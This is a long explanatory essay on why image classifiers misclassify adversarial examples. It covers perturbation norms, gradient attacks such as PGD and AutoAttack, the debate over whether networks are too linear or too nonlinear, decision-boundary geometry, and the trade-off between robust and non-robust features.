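# Why adversarial examples are hard to classify correctly

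## What it means to classify an adversarial example correctly

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, without changing its true label. In the usual demonstration, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, a program changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then mislabels the altered version, often with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) was among the first reports of this effect in deep networks, and most research since then has concerned image classifiers.

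One reason to study adversarial examples is security, since a spammer or a malware author gains from a classifier's mistakes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason. Networks outperform people on ordinary inputs in some tasks, yet small perturbations can reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing, which suggests that they reach decisions in a very different way from humans. Making the network label the altered image correctly is the obvious remedy, but it is a stronger requirement than it sounds, and stating it precisely takes some definitions.

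### From pixel values to a label

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a score for each class. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It returns ten scores and predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie and the predicted class changes.

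The simplest classifier computes each score as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so its boundary between two classes is flat: a line for two inputs and a hyperplane for more. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this limit with XOR, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, (0, 1) and (1, 0) need one label and (0, 0) and (1, 1) need the other, and no straight line separates the two pairs. Adding more layers of weighted sums does not help, because the layers together are equivalent to a single layer. Grosse's lecture notes *Multilayer Perceptrons* give the example of three linear layers, which compute W₃W₂W₁x, where the three matrices multiply out to one matrix.

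A nonlinear unit between the layers removes the limit. The commonest is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Jurafsky and Martin compute XOR with two such units feeding an output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The output is 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 − 2 = 0 at (1, 1), as XOR requires.

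The ReLUs in this tiny network divide the input square into two parts. Where x₁ + x₂ is below 1, h₂ is zero and the output is x₁ + x₂. Where the sum is above 1, both units are active and the output is 2 − x₁ − x₂. Both formulas are affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), and a part of input space on which the network computes a single affine function is called a linear region. If an output above one half means "1", the decision boundary is a pair of parallel lines, x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, which a single linear layer cannot produce.

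Every feed-forward ReLU network is piecewise linear because it is a composition of piecewise linear functions, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) explains. In higher dimensions, the regions where the network is linear are polyhedra. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) uses the number of regions to measure a model's flexibility, since this number can grow exponentially with depth. But *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in a freshly initialised network, the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, and its experiments suggest that the total remains far below the exponential maximum after training.

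### Which changes count as small

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written epsilon or ε, is the largest change allowed to an input in a given norm. For CIFAR-10, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses an l-infinity budget of 8/255, which lets every colour value move up or down by eight of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. The l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the l-infinity budget is 4/255.

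The allowed inputs form a ball around the image, which in the l-infinity norm is a cube with 3,072 dimensions. The two CIFAR-10 budgets permit very different perturbations. Under the l-infinity budget, an attacker can change all 3,072 values by 8/255, which gives a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. Under the l2 budget, an attacker can change one colour value by half its range if all the others stay the same.

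Let x be an image that the network correctly labels c. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for x as a valid image z that lies within the budget ε of x, measured in the chosen norm, and gets its highest score in a class other than c. This definition assumes that c is still the true label of z. The norm doesn't guarantee this, so researchers pick budgets small enough to make the assumption safe.

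A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues add the attacker's goal, which may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label, and argue that without a threat model nobody could falsify a claim of robustness. The usual assumption about knowledge is "white-box", meaning that the attacker has the network and all its weights. Cryptographers likewise do not count on keeping an algorithm secret. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm balls match real attackers poorly, but argue that a network which fails inside such a small ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

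The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. In the XOR network, raising both inputs by t changes the output by at most 2t, so the constant is 2 in the l-infinity norm. At (0, 0) the output is 0 and the label changes at 0.5, so no perturbation smaller than 0.25 can flip the label. This bound is tight because the point (0.25, 0.25) lies on the boundary. If a network has a small Lipschitz constant and a wide gap between its top two scores at an input, it has no adversarial examples near that input.

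### One point per image, or a whole ball

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the expected loss small, where the loss L measures how badly the network does on an image x with label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that expression:

ordinary risk = E [ L(θ, x, y) ]

robust risk = E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

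E is the average over images and their labels, and δ is the perturbation. The attacker picks the worst δ for each image separately, before averaging. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, both risks are error rates. One minus the ordinary risk is then the clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the network classifies correctly, and one minus the robust risk is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that it classifies correctly at every allowed perturbation.

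To classify an image robustly, a network has to be right at every point in a ball around the image, not just at the image itself. A single misclassified point in the ball counts as a failure, and a cube-shaped ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 2 to the power of 3,072 corners alone. A network can therefore score well on ordinary tests and still make errors next to almost every test image. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* conjectured that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable yet lie close to virtually every test case, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number.

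Random sampling is nearly useless for finding such errors. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. Classifying adversarial examples correctly can also require a much more complicated boundary, because one that merely separates the training images may cut through many of the balls around them. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks needed significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images.

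### How to search for errors

Since sampling fails, researchers use the network's gradients to search the ball. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a one-step attack. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats that attack in small steps. For an l-infinity budget, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start from the image itself or from a random point in the ball around it.
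2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign shows, for each value, whether a small increase or a small decrease raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed small step in that direction.
4. Project back into the ball: return any value that has left its allowed range to the nearest allowed one.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then check whether the label is wrong. If it is not, try again from another random start.

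If a colour value starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, four steps upward bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108.

The loss has many peaks inside the ball, so the search could easily stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

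Croce and Hein argue that PGD can also fail in practice because of its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the network is extremely confident. On one CIFAR-10 model, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. When they divided all the class scores by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, the gradient no longer vanished and the attack found many more errors.

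Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. Another, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The last, Square Attack, uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

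RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed budgets. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. Croce and colleagues also record any lower accuracy found with another attack. They exclude networks with zero gradients, random steps, or an optimisation loop that runs during classification, because these features often defeat the standard attacks without making the network much more robust.

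Even a good attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Anyone can confirm an error it finds by running the altered image through the network, but a failed search doesn't rule out an error. Checking the whole ball of allowed perturbations exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so nobody does it for large models.

Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The other ten count against robust accuracy too, because leaving an image unchanged is one of the allowed perturbations. PGD finds adversarial examples for 30 of the 90, and a second attack finds them for 8 more, which leaves 52. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 52%, and a stronger attack might lower that bound. If someone can prove for 35 of the 52 that no allowed perturbation changes the label, robust accuracy is between 35% and 52%.

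### Correcting, rejecting and proving

Robust accuracy measures how often a network labels altered inputs correctly, such as by calling an altered image of a cat a cat. A designer may settle for a weaker goal and add a detector, which lets the system reject an input instead of labelling it. Rejecting the altered image prevents a wrong label without providing the right one, so it helps only where something else, such as a human reviewer, can take over.

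A designer may also want a proof that the label is stable. Such a proof gives a certified radius, a distance from the image within which the prediction does not change. A stable label can still be wrong. A network that labels every image "cat" has an unlimited certified radius, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, is 10%. A certificate therefore counts towards robust accuracy only if the certified label is correct.

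Most early defences tried to classify adversarial examples correctly. In November 2017, Carlini and Wagner published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study of ten detectors. They cited eight papers that proposed defences of this kind and wrote that most of the defences did not work. A page later they made the stronger claim that no defence had yet classified adversarial examples correctly. They said researchers had turned to detection because of this difficulty, but they did not explain why correct classification is so hard.

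## Whether networks are fragile because they are too nonlinear or too linear

Carlini and Wagner left open a question that already had two opposite answers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* attributes both the success and the odd behaviour of deep networks to their expressiveness, meaning the wide range of functions they can represent, and suggests that adversarial examples arise because a network's output is a highly nonlinear function of its input. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are fragile because they are too linear. Goodfellow and Szegedy worked on both papers. The answer determines whether correcting the errors requires a simpler function, if networks are too nonlinear, or a more complicated one, if they are too linear.

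### Pockets of error

According to the nonlinear explanation, a deep network can bend its decision boundary so freely that small pockets of wrong labels form near almost every image. The pockets take up so little volume that ordinary test images and images with random noise added almost never land in one.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turned the earlier comparison with rational numbers into an explicit classifier. It is meant to separate positive numbers from negative ones, and it labels every irrational number correctly and every rational number wrongly. A number drawn at random from the real line is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier makes no mistakes on a random test set. But every number has mislabeled rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

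The example doesn't show that networks work this way, and Tanay and Griffin asked why training would produce such a strange rule. A ReLU network also cannot match the analogy exactly, because it has a finite number of linear regions, so its pockets could be small but not infinitely fine.

The pocket hypothesis has testable consequences. A perturbation that goes slightly too far should come out on the other side of the pocket. Separately trained networks should have their pockets in different places. A classifier too simple to form pockets should have no adversarial examples. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the original experiments had already found them for softmax regression, which computes a single layer of weighted sums and converts them into probabilities.

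### Many small changes that add up

The linear explanation starts from that simple case. Let the score be a weighted sum of the n pixel values, with weights w, and let δ be the perturbation:

score of the altered image = w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ

The attacker can change each value by at most ε and wants w · δ to be as large as possible. The best choice is to raise every value whose weight is positive by ε and lower every value whose weight is negative by ε, which makes δ = ε sign(w). Each value then adds ε times the size of its weight. If m is the average size of a weight, the total is:

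largest shift in the score = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε m n

The budget ε does not depend on the number of input values, n, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to n. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072 and ε is 8/255. If the average weight has size 0.01, each value moves the score by only about 0.0003 on average, but together they move it by about 0.96.

Random changes of the same size have far less effect because most of them cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and the sign of each change is random, the typical shift is ε m √n, or about 0.017. The aligned change is about 55 times as effective, although both change every value by exactly 8/255. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) similarly proves that, for linear classifiers and Euclidean distance, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to adversarial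 perturbations by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. Errors under random noise can therefore be rare without tiny pockets, because a flat boundary close to the image has the same effect.

A deep network has no single set of weights w, but near any given image a straight-line approximation can stand in for it:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

The gradient ∇ₓL now plays the part of w. The same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that PGD repeats in smaller steps:

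altered image = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, no perturbation in the cube increases the loss more than this one. For a deep network, the method works well only if the gradient at the image still roughly describes how the loss changes across the cube. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it would, because designers choose units such as ReLUs for their nearly linear behaviour, which makes networks easier to train. Designers also tune networks of sigmoid units, whose S-shaped response flattens at both ends, so that the units stay mostly in the steep, nearly straight middle.

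They tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. That is about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but the digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read the altered versions. Softmax regression misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images.

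A successful one-step attack shows that the gradient at the image points towards an error, but that error could lie in a small, isolated pocket. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore varied the size of the step and found that the wrong labels occupied continuous stretches along the attack direction. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* describes a similar experiment on an image of a car. The perturbation is scaled from −10 to 10 times its normal size, and the class scores follow nearly straight lines far from the data.

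Behaviour that far from an image has limited bearing on the small ball around it, because a function can be straight over long distances and still bend inside that ball. Long-range linearity does explain why networks give confident labels to meaningless inputs, since a linear score keeps growing with distance. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed Gaussian noise to an MNIST maxout network, it gave some digit a probability above one half in 98.35% of cases.

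Better evidence against pockets comes from transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others. Goodfellow and colleagues generated examples on a deep maxout network and tested them on a shallow softmax classifier. When both models misclassified an example, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. If each network had its own separate pockets, there would be little reason to expect a deep network and a linear classifier to agree. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all partly resemble the linear classifier for that task, though they acknowledged that this does not explain every shared mistake. They also found that averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks did not help much. An attack designed against the whole group still produced a 91.1% error rate, and one designed against a single member produced 87.9%.

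### Why dimension and linearity are not enough

Tanay and Griffin objected that the derivation accounts only for the change in the score. If the number of pixels n increases while the typical pixel and the typical weight stay the same, the original score w · x also grows in proportion to n. The perturbation therefore shifts the score by the same fraction of its original value, however many pixels there are.

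The objection is easier to see with a formula for the distance to the boundary. Let g be the gap between the score of the correct class and the score of its nearest rival, and let w now hold the weights that produce this gap. The label changes when the gap reaches zero, so:

smallest change per value that flips the label = g / (m n)

With the earlier numbers, m n is 30.72. A gap of 0.5 disappears when every value changes by about 4/255, well within the budget of 8/255. A gap of 2 disappears only when every value changes by nearly 17/255, so that image is safe within the budget. The full budget produces the same shift of 0.96 in both cases, and whether this causes an error depends on the size of the gap.

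Tanay and Griffin tested the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST images of threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the dimension n by about 51. They filled in the new pixels by interpolation, added some noise to both versions, and trained a linear classifier on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. They needed perturbations with an l2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones to get 99% of the test digits misclassified. The larger perturbation is spread over many more pixels, so the typical change per pixel is about 0.16 in both cases. The higher dimension therefore did not make the classifier more fragile.

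They also built a high-dimensional linear problem that had no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 × 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and gave nearly equal weight to every pixel on the right. Pushing an image to the decision boundary turned its right half grey, and pushing it further produced a real member of the other class. They concede that the example is artificial, but it refutes the claim that linearity and high dimension are sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

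Tanay and Griffin attributed the fragility of linear classifiers to the angle of the boundary. Suppose one measurement equals +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while another measurement is almost exactly zero for every image. A classifier that uses only the informative measurement has its boundary at a distance of 1 from each class. A classifier that adds ten times the other measurement gives the same labels to all the data, but its boundary is tilted and passes within about 0.1 of each class. Tanay and Griffin found that a strong penalty on large weights limited this tilting, while a weak one allowed it. They also noted that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are easy to see and resemble the difference between an average three and an average seven. The perturbations that fool deep networks on photographs look like faint noise, so fragility in linear models may not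 be the same phenomenon.

Fawzi and colleagues blamed the classifier's lack of flexibility. Their example uses small square images with either one vertical line or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount *a* in the vertical class and darker by *a* in the horizontal class. No linear classifier can recognise the orientation of the line, but one that adds up all the pixels separates the classes perfectly by their brightness. Changing every pixel by *a* takes the image to the boundary, so the smaller *a* is, the more fragile the classifier is. They showed that no other perfectly accurate linear classifier is more robust. A quadratic classifier can respond to the orientation instead, because it can multiply pixel values together, and only a change that visibly redraws the line will fool it.

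The example has the same structure as XOR, except that a faint brightness cue lets the linear classifier label every image correctly without learning the intended distinction. Fawzi and colleagues derived upper limits on robustness for all linear and all quadratic classifiers, whatever the training method. For a linear classifier, the limit depends on the distance between the average images of the two classes. If that distance is small, an accurate linear classifier must be fragile.

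Their explanation fits deep networks less well, because deep networks are much more flexible than a quadratic. Goodfellow and colleagues make this point with the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. A deep network can therefore represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still gives different images different labels. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a function, and ordinary training does not require the network to learn one.

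### Units that respond only near one point

If networks are fragile because they are too linear, replacing their units with more nonlinear ones should make them less fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues tried radial basis function (RBF) units. An RBF unit responds most strongly near one stored point and less with distance in every direction, whereas a linear unit responds to every input that lies far enough in a certain direction.

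A shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the MNIST digits altered by FGSM, compared with 99.9% for softmax regression, and its confidence was very low when it was wrong. On pure noise, it never gave any digit a probability above one half. Goodfellow and colleagues describe such networks as naturally immune to adversarial examples, but only in the sense that their confidence is low when they are fooled. That low confidence could help a detector.

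RBF units also generalise poorly. The same digit shifted a few pixels to the side may end up far from the stored point. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to combine the resistance of RBF units with the accuracy of deep networks by training several models with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks. Every model that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training set.

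"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that the near-linearity that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to attack. Gradient descent works well on nearly linear networks because a small change in a weight has a predictable effect on the output, and an attacker benefits when a small change in a pixel does too. The paper suggests that better optimisation methods might eventually make more nonlinear models trainable. Its experiments support only the narrower conclusion that the nonlinear models available in 2014 were hard to train. It also reports that training an ordinary maxout network on FGSM examples made it much more resistant without any new kind of unit.

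In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) recounts how researchers first blamed adversarial examples on the nonlinearity that gives deep networks much of their power, then decided that the networks were too linear far from their training data. He argues that both linearity and nonlinearity may be indispensable, and writes that it is unclear how a model could categorise images correctly without both. Image classifiers combine nearly linear operations, which resemble the "simple cells" of the visual cortex, with strongly nonlinear ones such as max-pooling, which resembles the "complex cells". Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, which helps a network recognise an object despite changes in its position or pose.

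His argument rests on the lack of a known alternative, so somebody may still find one. But the need for some nonlinearity is already proven, because a linear classifier cannot compute XOR. Designers can still choose how the nonlinearity behaves near an image.

### Counting linear regions along a line

For several years, researchers argued about linearity without measuring it directly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) computes every linear region that a straight line through a network's input space crosses. Along the line, the input to each ReLU in the first layer changes at a constant rate, so it passes through zero at most once, and simple division gives the point where it does. These points cut the line into pieces on which the first layer is affine. The algorithm then repeats the calculation for the next layer within each piece.

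The XOR network gives a small example. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the input to the second ReLU is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches zero halfway. This divides the line into two pieces, and the output rises from 0 to 1 on the first and falls back to 0 on the second.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the algorithm to the line between a test image and an FGSM version of it that the network labelled differently. The line crossed many linear regions, whereas they reasoned that the linear explanation, taken literally, puts both images in the same one. They also compared the number of regions crossed per unit of distance in the attack direction and in random directions. For ordinarily trained networks, they report that the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many as a random one. The quartiles were 0.99 and 1.76, so in about a quarter of the comparisons the attack direction crossed no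 more regions per unit of distance than the random one.

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared ordinary networks with networks trained to be robust, either on PGD examples or with DiffAI, which computes bounds on the network's output over a whole set of inputs. The same change in input crossed up to five times fewer regions in the robustly trained networks. This is consistent with the view that nonlinearity causes fragility, but Sotoudeh and Thakur leave the cause open. Having fewer regions might make a network robust, robust training might remove regions as a side effect, or something else might cause both.

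They also recognised that their count tests a stronger claim than the linear explanation requires. The number of regions along the line doesn't matter to an attacker who uses the gradient at the image, as long as the gradient is nearly the same in all of them. They therefore compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient in each region along the line. The average difference would be near zero if the linear approximation were good, but it exceeded 250%.

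That number counts against the straight-line approximation as an accurate description of the network. It counts less against the idea that errors come from many small changes adding up, because a large difference can have several causes. If the gradient keeps its direction and grows to 3.5 times its original size, the difference is exactly 250%, and FGSM becomes more effective than the approximation predicts. If the gradient changes direction, the attack becomes less effective. A very small gradient at the clean image also inflates the percentage, and Croce and Hein found that confident networks can have very small loss gradients. An average over all the images cannot distinguish these cases.

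### The boundary around 100 images

Testing a network along a line covers only one direction, so it cannot show whether an error belongs to a small pocket or a large region. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the boundary in many directions around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the paper's networks classified correctly.

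For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on for up to 50 directions. These directions span a subspace around the image. To find out what happens between them, the researchers drew 100 random directions within the subspace and located the boundary along each one by repeatedly halving an interval.

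For most images, the boundary was not much farther away between the directions that the search found than along them, which is evidence against narrow pockets of error. In some cases, however, it did extend much farther away between them. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as the researchers added dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. Perturbations became noticeable only beyond the 50th direction for the ordinarily trained network and at about the 20th for the adversarially trained one. Paiton and colleagues conclude that errors fill large continuous subspaces, and they reject both isolated pockets and sharp spikes of the boundary towards the image as explanations.

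Random noise can be harmless even though these adversarial subspaces are large. A 50-dimensional subspace is a small part of a 3,072-dimensional space, so on average only about 1.6% of a random perturbation's squared length falls within it, which corresponds to about 13% of its length. A random perturbation therefore has to be about eight times as long as one confined to the subspace to move the image equally far within it.

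Paiton and colleagues also measured how sharply the boundary curves. At each boundary point, they computed the principal curvatures, which describe how strongly the surface bends along a set of perpendicular directions, with zero meaning locally flat. The boundary next to adversarial examples curved more than the boundary between two ordinary test images, and it curved more within the subspaces that the search found than within random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially close to the images. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

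Each search in the study finds a short perturbation that may not be the shortest, so the measured distances are upper bounds. Paiton and colleagues report only boundary points with valid pixel values, which cover at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. Halving an interval finds one place where the label changes, but it can miss a small pocket of error nearer the image. The measurements are therefore strong evidence for large regions of error but weaker evidence against small pockets.

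The curvature results also cannot be combined directly with the region counts, because the two studies measured different things. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the places where the function of a ReLU network changes slope. Paiton and colleagues measured how much a smooth surface bends, and left networks with non-smooth units such as ReLUs to future work. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at edges, so its curvature is zero on each piece and undefined where the pieces meet. Both studies still found that robust training makes networks straighter near the images.

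### Kinks, curvature and slope

Much of the apparent conflict comes from using "nonlinear" for several different properties. A network can have many kinks, where it passes from one linear region to another. Its score can curve strongly, so that the slope changes a lot over a short distance. The score can also have a steep slope, even if it is perfectly linear.

The made-up cases below show how these properties differ. In each, the gap between the scores of the correct class and its rival starts at 0.5, and the attacker moves every pixel value by up to 8/255 in a fixed direction. The slope is how much the gap falls per unit of change. The label changes if the gap falls by more than 0.5.

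| Slope along the attack direction | Linear regions crossed | Fall predicted from the slope at the image | Actual fall | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 throughout | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | changes |
| alternates between 29 and 31 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.94 | changes |
| alternates between 4 and 6 | 20 | 0.13 | 0.16 | stays |
| 5 for the first half, then 60 | 2 | 0.16 | 1.02 | changes |

The number of regions does not predict the outcome, since two of the cases cross 20 regions and only the steep one produces an error. A perfectly linear score also fails if it is steep, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued. Local linearity is high when the slope is nearly constant, so that a straight-line approximation at the image predicts the output accurately across the budget. This makes a network easy to analyse, but the network is robust only if the slope is also small compared with the gap.

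In the last case, the score bends sharply. The gradient at the image predicts a harmless fall of 0.16, but the actual fall is more than six times as large. Nonlinearity causes the error, and anyone relying on the gradient at the image would fail to predict it. The gradient differences that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured suggest that bending on this scale may be common in ordinary networks, but they don't show how often it determines the label.

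The linear and nonlinear explanations can both be partly right. The linear argument still holds if kinks change the slope only slightly. ReLU networks with random weights are full of kinks, but Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved that they have adversarial examples because they are locally very similar to random linear functions. Curvature still matters because it makes the score fall faster or slower than the gradient at the image predicts.

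This distinction also explains why robustly trained networks are closer to linear near the images, as later measurements showed, even though Goodfellow and colleagues expected resistance to require more nonlinearity. A robust network has to keep its scores nearly steady throughout the ball around each image and still change them between images of different classes. It should be close to flat within each ball, but it has to be nonlinear across the whole input space, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere and cannot level off around the images.

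### Which nonlinearity claim survives

Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) wrote in their survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, that no explanation of adversarial examples was fully accepted. But the evidence rules out some versions of the nonlinearity claim. Errors stretch continuously along the attack direction, transfer to a linear classifier and fill subspaces of dozens of dimensions, so "isolated pockets" describes them poorly. The number of linear regions is also a poor measure of fragility. It tends to fall when robustness rises, but the kinks between regions cause no errors unless they change the slope enough.

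Nonlinearity cannot be the only cause of fragility, because linear classifiers can be fragile too. It also does not make fragility inevitable. Paiton and colleagues found that changing the training method alters the decision boundary far more than changing the architecture does, so networks with the same nonlinear units can differ greatly in how much an input must change before they misclassify it.

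The nonlinearity that makes accurate classification possible still leaves room for steep slopes and sharp bends next to almost every image. Nonlinear layers let a network fit the training images with many different functions, and ordinary training chooses among them by their outputs at those images. It does not directly limit the slope in the ball around each image, or how much the slope may grow a short distance away. Some methods penalise curvature directly during training, which makes sense if bending contributes to the errors.

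This explains how a network can be both accurate and fragile, but not why separately trained networks are so often fragile in the same directions. If training produced an arbitrary function that fits the images, an attack on one network would be unlikely to work on another.

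## Input features that predict well but are easily altered

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict the label but are easily altered. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so an imperceptible texture can count as much as a tail or a pair of ears. If an attacker can reverse that texture within the perturbation budget, the network changes its answer, even though the texture does predict the label in unaltered images. Separately trained networks would be vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions if they had all learned the same easily altered patterns.

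Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature scaled to average zero over the data, their two conditions amount to:

useful: E [ y · f(x) ] > 0

robust: E [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A robust feature still predicts the right label on average when the attacker picks the worst perturbation δ for each image. A non-robust feature predicts the label on unaltered images but fails under this attack. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two. In the line images that Fawzi and colleagues constructed, the orientation of the line is robust and the faint difference in brightness is non-robust.

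### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial problem in which a very accurate classifier has to be fragile. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

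Suppose there are d = 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of η = 0.03 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

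Now the attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class:

average before the attack, for y = +1: mean 0.03, standard deviation 0.01, positive 99.9% of the time

average after the attack, for y = +1: mean −0.03, standard deviation 0.01, positive 0.1% of the time

The shift is small compared with the ordinary variation of each feature, yet it makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. It barely affects the strong feature, which would have to move by more than 1 to change sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has clean and robust accuracies of 95%. Relying on the weak features raises clean accuracy to 99.9% but reduces robust accuracy to 0.1%.

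A better way of combining the features cannot avoid this conflict. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 1% of unaltered inputs. When the attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right, the result looks like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such unaltered inputs make up 5% of the data, so the classifier can mislabel at most a fifth of them, and it can therefore label at most a fifth of these attacked inputs correctly. The attacked inputs come from 95% of the data, which limits robust accuracy to 0.95 × 20% = 19%. The other 5% of the data cannot raise the limit, because labeling those inputs correctly after an attack would reduce clean accuracy even more.

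Tsipras and colleagues prove the general version for a strong feature that is right with probability p:

robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) × clean error rate

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. This limit applies to every classifier, linear or not, and more training data does not raise it.

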